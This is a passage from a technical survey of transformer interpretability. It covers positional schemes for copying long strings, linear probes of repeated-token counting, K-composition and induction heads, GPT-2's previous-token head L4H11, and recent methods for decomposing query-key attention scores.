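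In the theoretical construction, the first layer records each source token's distance from the start of the source and each copied token's distance from the start of the copy. The second layer looks for the source position one step further on. With $\delta_t$ and $\delta_j$ for the distances of the current and the attended token, and $q_h$ for the period of head $h$, its score is proportional to

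$$\sum_h \left[ \cos \frac{2\pi (\delta_j - \delta_t - 1)}{q_h} - 1 \right]$$

This value is zero at the right position and negative everywhere else. After the last letter, the right position holds the marker that ends the source, and the model stops. The search doesn't use the letters, so repeated letters don't disrupt it.

Guo and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 2,000 letters and compared several position schemes. The table shows the share of strings nearly 2,000 letters long that the models copied perfectly, including the end marker, averaged over three training runs. At each step, the models received the correct preceding letters.

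| Position scheme | Layers | Random | Repetitive | Single letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| RoPE | 6 | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| ALiBi | 6 | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| ALiBi variant with hard windows | 6 | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
| Sinusoidal | 6 | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Value rotation | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three RoPE runs varied widely. Their standard deviation of 0.367 implies that the best run copied about two thirds of the single-letter strings correctly, so RoPE makes the task hard to learn but not impossible.

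On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, the value-rotation models correctly copied 98.0% of random strings, 99.6% of repetitive strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings. At 5,008 letters, just past the point where the remainders start again, accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on repetitive ones. This sharp drop is good evidence that the models use the remainders. On single-letter strings of that length, the three runs scored 73%, 91% and 3%. Confusing two positions in a single-letter string can cause an error only if one of them holds the end marker.

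A control experiment applied rotations with the same four periods to the queries and keys instead of the values. These models trained for longer but copied no string of 2,000 letters correctly. On single-letter strings, they predicted every letter but never the end marker. However, their training loss had stalled at about 0.4, and a failure to learn a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Guo and colleagues leave open whether rotating queries and keys could work as well.

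### Counts that do not reach the answer

The research on copying examines whether a model's states still contain a repetition's length. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for it directly in the states of five small models. He gave each model a list of "apple" repeated ten times and asked how many times the word appears.

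To compare the answers with the internal states, he trained linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of a state's entries. For each model, he used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 copies and took the last token's state after every layer. He trained each probe on 12 prompts and used it to predict the count for the remaining one. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

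| Model | Answer (correct: 10) | Probe $R^2$, earlier layers | Probe $R^2$, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | above 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | up to 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | up to 0.985 | 0.84 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe failed on the embeddings, with an $R^2$ of −0.17, but succeeded right after the first layer. The last prompt token is the same in every prompt, so its embedding contains no information about the list. The first layer's attention can add the count, because the share of attention on "apple" rises with the number of copies. If the exponentiated scores sum to 50 for all other tokens and equal 1 for each "apple", the share grows from 0.06 for 3 copies to 0.23 for 15, almost in a straight line, so a linear probe can easily read it.

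For counts from 3 to 15, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.99 is typically off by about 0.4 words, but one with an $R^2$ of 0.84 is off by 1.5 words, even though Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. Each extra "apple" also makes the prompt longer, so a probe might measure prompt length instead of the count.

Venkatesh concludes that an MLP late in the network overwrites the correct count. He applied the model's output matrix to intermediate states to find which number scored highest at each one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in the 14th of 16 layers changes the top-scoring number from 12 to 8. But just before that MLP, the top-scoring number was 12 for every list length he tested from 8 to 15, so it was already wrong for ten words. With the MLP's output set to zero, the model's answer for ten words was still 8.

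The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B. Venkatesh replaced the output of the MLP in the 26th of 28 layers with its average over lists of different words. The model then counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 words correctly, and its answer for ten words moved from 14 to 11. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars led to the right answer for ten words. So in these short lists, the error comes mainly from how later layers use the count, though replacing one MLP's output does not fully correct it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar pattern for counting letters within words.

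Longer lists show a mixture of both faults. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count letters separated by commas. The median model counted reliably up to 50 items and the best up to 627. Dai and Fan also trained probes on the internal states of six open-weight models. Beyond the length a model could count, the early-layer reading still rose with the true count in all six, but more slowly, and the last-layer reading fell. No layer gave the exact count any more, so the representation had weakened before later layers lost the rest. When they mixed the counted item with others, they found that count and total length have nearly separate directions in the models' states, which eases the worry about prompt length.

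### Identical values, precision or later processing

Identical values prevent a model from telling how long a repetition is only if it can attend to no other token and position does not affect the values. In that case, higher precision, more layers or a better MLP would not help, because the states do not differ. If the context also contains a BOS token or an instruction, identical values explain only why the signal about length is weak. Sink neurons have a separate effect, which is that they can make a long repetition look like the start of a text.

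Limited precision can erase a weak signal, and it should erase the difference between 300 and 301 copies long before the difference between 300 and 400. The Gemma measurements fit this pattern, but some counting errors don't. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went beyond the length it could count, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, with the last digit still correct. The model reasons in text before it answers, so the error may have arisen there, but an imprecise representation of the length would have made the last digit wrong first.

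Later processing best explains the miscounting of ten apples, since the probes find the count and changing the separator can correct the answer. The separator also matters in longer lists, where one model that Dai and Fan tested counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. The cause of large models' copying failures is less clear. Those models have distinct tokens in their prompts and fail far below the lemma's threshold, and no one has probed their states during the task. Ambiguous matching could cause the same overruns even if those states still encoded the length.

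## What carries over to the layers after the first

A first-layer head that ignores position gives the same output at the end of "A B C A" as at the end of "A C B A". A second-layer head can distinguish the two texts because its queries and keys include information that first-layer heads moved between positions. The token embeddings are still one of several contributions to its attention scores.

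### Expanding a second-layer score

Elhage and colleagues work out these parts for models that have attention layers but no MLPs, leaving normalisation aside. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$, and let $m_i$ be everything that the first-layer heads add there:

$$m_i = \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h \sum_{l \le i} a^h_{il} \, e_l$$

The second layer receives $e_i + m_i$, so the score of a second-layer head is

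$$\sqrt{d_k} \, s_{ij} = (e_i + m_i)^\top W_{QK} \, (e_j + m_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms.

| Term | Name | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top W_{QK} \, e_j$ | token-only path | current token and attended token |
| $m_i^\top W_{QK} \, e_j$ | Q-composition | information moved to the current position, and the attended token |
| $e_i^\top W_{QK} \, m_j$ | K-composition | current token, and information moved to the attended position |
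| $m_i^\top W_{QK} \, m_j$ | Q- and K-composition | information moved to both positions |

The token-only path is a table of scores for token pairs, like the one that gives all the scores in the first layer. The other three terms depend on the first layer's attention weights, and therefore on the rest of the text.

Heads can also compose through their values. In V-composition, a second-layer head passes on information that a first-layer head has already moved. This changes what the second head adds to a position but not where it attends. When Elhage and colleagues removed all such paths from a two-layer model while keeping its attention patterns fixed, its predictions hardly got worse.

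In a model with MLPs, the split is less clean. The first MLP applies a nonlinear function to the embedding and the attention output together, so its output doesn't separate into a part from the token and a part from the context.

### Induction heads

K-composition makes induction heads possible. The construction starts with a previous-token head in the first layer, which adds information about each token to the position after it. If this head puts all its attention on the previous token and has the matrices $W_O^p$ and $W_V^p$, the K-composition term becomes

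$$e_i^\top \, W_{QK} W_O^p W_V^p \, e_{j-1}$$

This is again a table over pairs of tokens, but its columns stand for the token before the attended one. If its values are highest where the two tokens are the same, the second-layer head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

Suppose such a match adds 5 to the score and nothing else affects it. At the end of "A B C A", only "B" comes right after an "A", so it gets 98% of the attention. At the end of "A C B A", "C" gets 98%. Without position effects, the token-only path can't produce this difference, because it gives "B" the same score in both texts.

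To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a measure of K-composition from the weights:

$$\frac{\| W_{QK} W_O^h W_V^h \|}{\| W_{QK} \| \, \| W_O^h W_V^h \|}$$

Here $\| \cdot \|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $h$ is the first-layer head. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, stood out, and it composed with only some of the second-layer heads. A software bug affected the published figure, and they later posted a correction, so a separate test on random tokens is better evidence. They repeated a random sequence three times, so that ordinary word statistics would be no help, and the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token.

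Most second-layer heads in this model showed little composition of any kind. They worked roughly like extra first-layer heads, so token-pair tables still described much of the second layer.

The previous-token head doesn't need token identity. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines one in the first layer of a two-layer model with position embeddings. With only position vectors as input, the head put nearly all its attention on the previous token. With only token embeddings, it put nearly all its attention on BOS. With both, it divided most of its attention between BOS and the previous token, while the current token and the one two places back got about 0.07 each. The position-only run may exaggerate the effect of position because, if the model normalises its input, it scales a position vector on its own up to the length that the token and position vectors usually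 have together.

In the same model, a repeated pair of tokens was also not always enough for induction. When "A B" came right after BOS, the model gave "B" an average probability of 0.055 after the next "A". When the text had no BOS and began with "A B", the probability was about 0.000007, likely because the model always had a BOS token in training.

### Effective embeddings

Researchers often extend token-pair tables to later layers by replacing the token embedding with an effective embedding, which includes the first MLP's output for that token:

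$$\hat e(t) = E[t] + \mathrm{MLP}_1\big(\mathrm{norm}(E[t])\big)$$

As in the first layer, each token has one fixed vector, so a later head's query and key matrices give one score for each pair of tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the same construction for GPT-2's position vectors when they traced the model's attention sink.

The method assumes that the first layer's attention makes little difference. It leaves out the attention output and, in most models, gives the MLP the wrong input. In GPT-2 small, this removes the signals about topic, language and repeated words that Gibson found in the first layer's neurons. The MLP's input is right in Pythia-6.9B because attention and the MLP run in parallel.

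In several Llama models, including the output that the heads would have if the token attended only to itself gives a poor approximation of the token's state in the middle of a sentence. In a RoPE model, the result is exactly the state of a token that stands alone in a text, and these Llama models turn that state into a massive activation, as they do at the start of any text. The tables that Im and colleagues made for Pythia-1.4B, from one token at a time, may have the same problem.

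### Do early layers process mainly nearby text?

To measure directly how much context matters, interpretability researchers took passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and deleted all but the last few tokens. They compared the final token's running vector with its vector in the full passage. Before taking the cosine similarity, they subtracted the average vector over all tokens, because running vectors share a large component that makes any two look alike.

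Researchers wanted to test the hypothesis that early layers, roughly the first 10–20%, process mainly local text. These layers would join the pieces of words and phrases, and later layers would bring in information from further back in the text. This seems plausible because a piece such as "iens" means little until the model has combined it with "_sap".

With the last five tokens kept, the similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually over about ten layers and then levelled off. With only BOS and the current token kept, the similarity was much lower, even right after the first layer. So neighbouring tokens change a token's vector considerably within a single layer, and an effective embedding misses this change. Even with ten tokens of context, the similarity was usually noticeably below 1, so more distant text also has some influence early on.

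The results behind this average varied widely by kind of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, ordinary words and word pieces had almost the same vectors as in the full passage. Common words such as "the" and "which" matched less well, and punctuation matched worst. A comma doesn't need to be combined with other tokens to form a word, so the model may start using it for longer-range information immediately. Earlier research found that commas can summarise the sentiment of a clause, which may be longer than ten tokens. Full stops are a special case because some are attention sinks, and shortening the text may turn an ordinary full stop into one. Head 5 in GPT-2's first layer, a long-range duplicate-token head, is another exception.

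The test is weaker evidence about what different layers do. The curves for five and ten tokens fall in the same layers, most steeply in the early ones. This suggests that information from more than ten tokens back also arrives early. A small difference in the first layer can also grow in later layers without any new long-range attention. The researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and that their claim is about text 100 tokens back.

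Measuring how far each head attends would be more direct, although it would have to exclude attention to sinks. Shortening a text also removes terms from the softmax denominator, so nearby tokens get larger weights even if no head used the distant ones.

### Adding tokens that mean nothing

In the opposite experiment, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted a long run of slashes between a model's instructions and a mathematics question. Accuracy rose slightly, for example from 72.3% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark. The denominator also explains this increase.

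Take a token in the question, and let $Z$ be the sum of its exponentiated scores with the original tokens and $S$ the sum of those with the slashes. If the slashes leave the original scores unchanged, every original weight shrinks by the same factor:

$$\lambda = \frac{Z}{Z + S}$$

In a RoPE model, all the slashes have the same first-layer value $v$, so the head's output becomes

$$o' = \lambda \, o + (1 - \lambda) \, W_O v$$

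If $Z$ is 50 and $S$ is 10, each original weight drops by 17%, and the output shifts towards the output for a slash. This calculation is exact only within the question, because the slashes also push the instructions further from the question, which under RoPE changes the scores between the two.

Shi and colleagues plotted the average attention that each original token receives in Qwen2.5-7B-Math, with and without slashes. They saw the expected drop in the first layer, but the two sets of averages had no systematic relation in the second and third layers. Shi and colleagues suggest that by then the model has mixed in so much information from the context that the direct effect disappears.

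In the first layer, the slashes leave the scores between the question's tokens unchanged and only enlarge the softmax denominator. But the first layer then adds a different output to each of those tokens than it would without the slashes. This changes the queries and keys in the second layer, so individual scores there can rise or fall.

This evidence comes from plots of averages for three layers of one model. An appendix states that most layers show the same phenomenon, which seems to contradict the comparison, but its plots are for different heads, so "layers" may be a mistake for "heads".

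Repeating the word "he" 55 times had a similar effect on attention and also improved accuracy, while a random sentence did not help. The random sentence would also lower the original first-layer attention weights, but its words have different value vectors, so it adds a mixture of them to the output, whereas the slashes add a single fixed direction.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

In GPT-2 small, the attention of head L4H11 depends on information that earlier layers have built up. Layers and heads are counted from 0, so this head is in the fifth layer. The previous token is, on average, the most attended position in 69 of the model's 144 heads, but in most of them only by a modest margin. The second most attended position gets a third as much attention as the previous token in L2H2 and L3H3, but only 1% as much in L4H11.

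L4H11 seems able to find the previous token without matching exact position vectors. When researchers replaced each position vector with the average over its block of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions had the same vector, the head's attention pattern barely changed. The model could also still copy "apple orange" and "orange apple" in the right order, with over 99% probability on the right first word. Its performance began to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100.

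#### Position information from the mask

The explanation they propose starts with the causal mask. An early head that attends evenly to all the text so far averages over one more token at each step. With $\bar p_j$ for the block-averaged position vector at $j$, the position part of this average is

$$\bar m_i = \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j \le i} \bar p_j, \qquad \bar m_{i+1} - \bar m_i = \frac{\bar p_{i+1} - \bar m_i}{i + 1}$$

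Two positions in the same block have the same $\bar p$ but different averages, so the head's output can restore the order that the blocks removed. At position 500, moving forward one token shifts the average by only about 0.2% of the gap between it and the current block's vector. For a head whose attention decays over about 50 tokens, as in GPT-2's context-averaging heads, the shift would be about 2%. The words also change the output at every step, so it isn't obvious how later heads pick up such small differences.

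An intervention supports the explanation. In the first four layers, the researchers stopped every fifth position from attending to the position before it. This disrupted L4H11's pattern even though the position vectors were intact.

One experiment tested what position information reaches later layers by running GPT-2 on 1,024 copies of one token and subtracting the average vector. The resulting vectors were almost the same whichever token was repeated. They trace out a helix, as the original position vectors do, but a different one, so a method based on the original vectors would misread position in later layers.

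#### Why identical neighbours cause trouble

L2H2 and similar early heads use these vectors to give higher scores to later positions in the neighbourhood of the current token. The mask removes everything after the current token, which would leave the current token with the highest score. But the same heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one. In simplified form, the score is

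$$s_{ij} \approx \alpha j - \beta \, [t_j = t_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, and measure scores relative to $\alpha i$. The current token has −3, the previous token −1 and the one before that −2, so the previous token wins.

If the previous token is the same word as the current one, it also loses 3 points and falls to −4, so the token two places back now has the highest score. The method relies on a difference between neighbouring tokens, so it fails when they are identical, even in a model whose position vectors distinguish them. The penalty depends on the pair of tokens and is the opposite of the preference for matching tokens in GPT-2's duplicate-token heads.

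L4H11 has no such penalty. Its scores have a separate peak at the previous token, and the researchers conclude that it combines signals from six earlier heads, including L2H2 and L3H3. If those heads mark the wrong token, L4H11 receives the wrong signal, which would explain why it has difficulty with repeated neighbours. Averaging the position information in blocks of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern. The same change just before L4H11 had little effect, as expected if the earlier heads had already found the previous token.

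Induction heads seem to use L4H11's information about which token came before. When GPT-2 had to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", it gave "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". The researchers then redirected L4H11's attention so that "pirate" received the information that "ninja" came before it. They also doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65%, and "turtle" fell to 26%. The doubling exaggerates the effect, but the change is in the direction K-composition predicts.

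### Reading queries and keys that contain context

Analyzing L4H11 required a series of experiments designed for one kind of head. Several methods from 2026 are meant to break down attention scores more generally, but they all need more than the model's weights.

#### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces $u_c v_c^\top$, where $v_c$ picks out one direction in the input and $u_c$ is the resulting output. They train these pieces on text. For any given token, only a few pieces should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the model's predictions. A head's score then becomes a sum over pairs of a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$:

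$$\sqrt{d_k} \, s_{ij} = \sum_{c, c'} (v_c \cdot n_i) \, (u_c \cdot R_{-\Delta} u_{c'}) \, (v_{c'} \cdot n_j)$$

The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance $\Delta$. The outer factors measure how strongly the two running vectors activate each piece, so computing them requires running the model on a text.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a RoPE model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and looked most closely at the second layer, which they call layer 1. In that layer, one query piece is necessary at 96.7% of tokens and one key piece at 99.8%. The pair raises attention scores at short distances in most of the layer's six heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

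Because both pieces are active almost everywhere, the preference for recent tokens hardly depends on the words. It resembles the distance curve that *TriAttention* derives from a head's average query and key. The preference is also spread across heads, so a label such as "previous-token head" would describe only part of it.

Other pairs of pieces depend on particular words. In one pair, the key piece responds to "it" and the query piece responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, so these verbs attend to an earlier "it", even one in an unrelated sentence. This is close to an entry in a token-pair table, although such tables are no longer exact in the second layer.

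The pieces don't fully reproduce the model. With all of them active, the prediction loss is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary ones, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, a loss the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. The predictions also move far from the original's when an optimiser searches long enough for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

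#### Comparing matched and unmatched keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that they choose in advance. They write prompts in which some keys match the query on that feature and others don't, and keep the other features the same as far as possible. Then they average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

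$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q \, k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q \, k_-^\top]$$

The main directions of this matrix show where the head represents the feature in its queries and keys. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, categories such as fruits or animals each took one direction. In prompts that list objects in labelled boxes, the order of the boxes took two or three directions, and the identity of the object usually took nine or ten.

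To check these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two tokens' keys. Much of the attention moved from one token to the other, but swapping random parts of the same size had far less effect. In the category test, some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other features.

They chose heads by their behaviour on these tasks and report nothing specific to early layers, but the method could help locate where context enters the keys. In the first layer of a RoPE model, the label "Z" has the same key before rotation whether its box comes second or fifth. If the prompts assign labels to boxes at random and always end in the same token, $\Delta C$ for order must be zero in that layer, apart from sampling noise. A nonzero result in a later layer would show that earlier layers had added information about order to the keys.

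#### Tracing one attention weight back to its sources

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain one attention weight in one prompt. They write each running vector as the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. They then split each contribution along the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, which pair each query direction with a key direction. They rank the parts by their effect on the weight and remove them, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times its value under uniform attention. Repeating this for the heads that produced the removed parts gives a circuit for the whole prompt. The method needs one run of the model per prompt.

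Since the token embedding is one of the contributions, the trace can show whether a later head attends to a word because of the word itself. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", part of the trace leads directly to the embedding of "Dallas". A language model described one of the signals in that part as names of major cities beginning with "D".

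The traces also show that different early heads in GPT-2 small can receive much the same signal. Franco and colleagues used a task in which the model must complete a sentence about two people with the right name, and compared typical circuits for the two possible orders of the names. The query-side signals to head 2 in the fourth layer for one order closely matched those to head 7 in the fifth layer for the other.

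Because this step removes parts until an attention weight falls, the fall can't confirm that the circuit matters for the model's answer. A separate test on the name task gives better evidence, since removing the traced signals changed performance more than removing random ones. The descriptions of these signals are less certain. In a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that distinguished their strongest examples from random text, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B.

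The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. If a word's identity reaches a later head through the first MLP, the method attributes that signal to the MLP and not to the token embedding. It can therefore understate how much of a later score comes from the word itself, because it misses the contribution that an effective embedding is meant to include.
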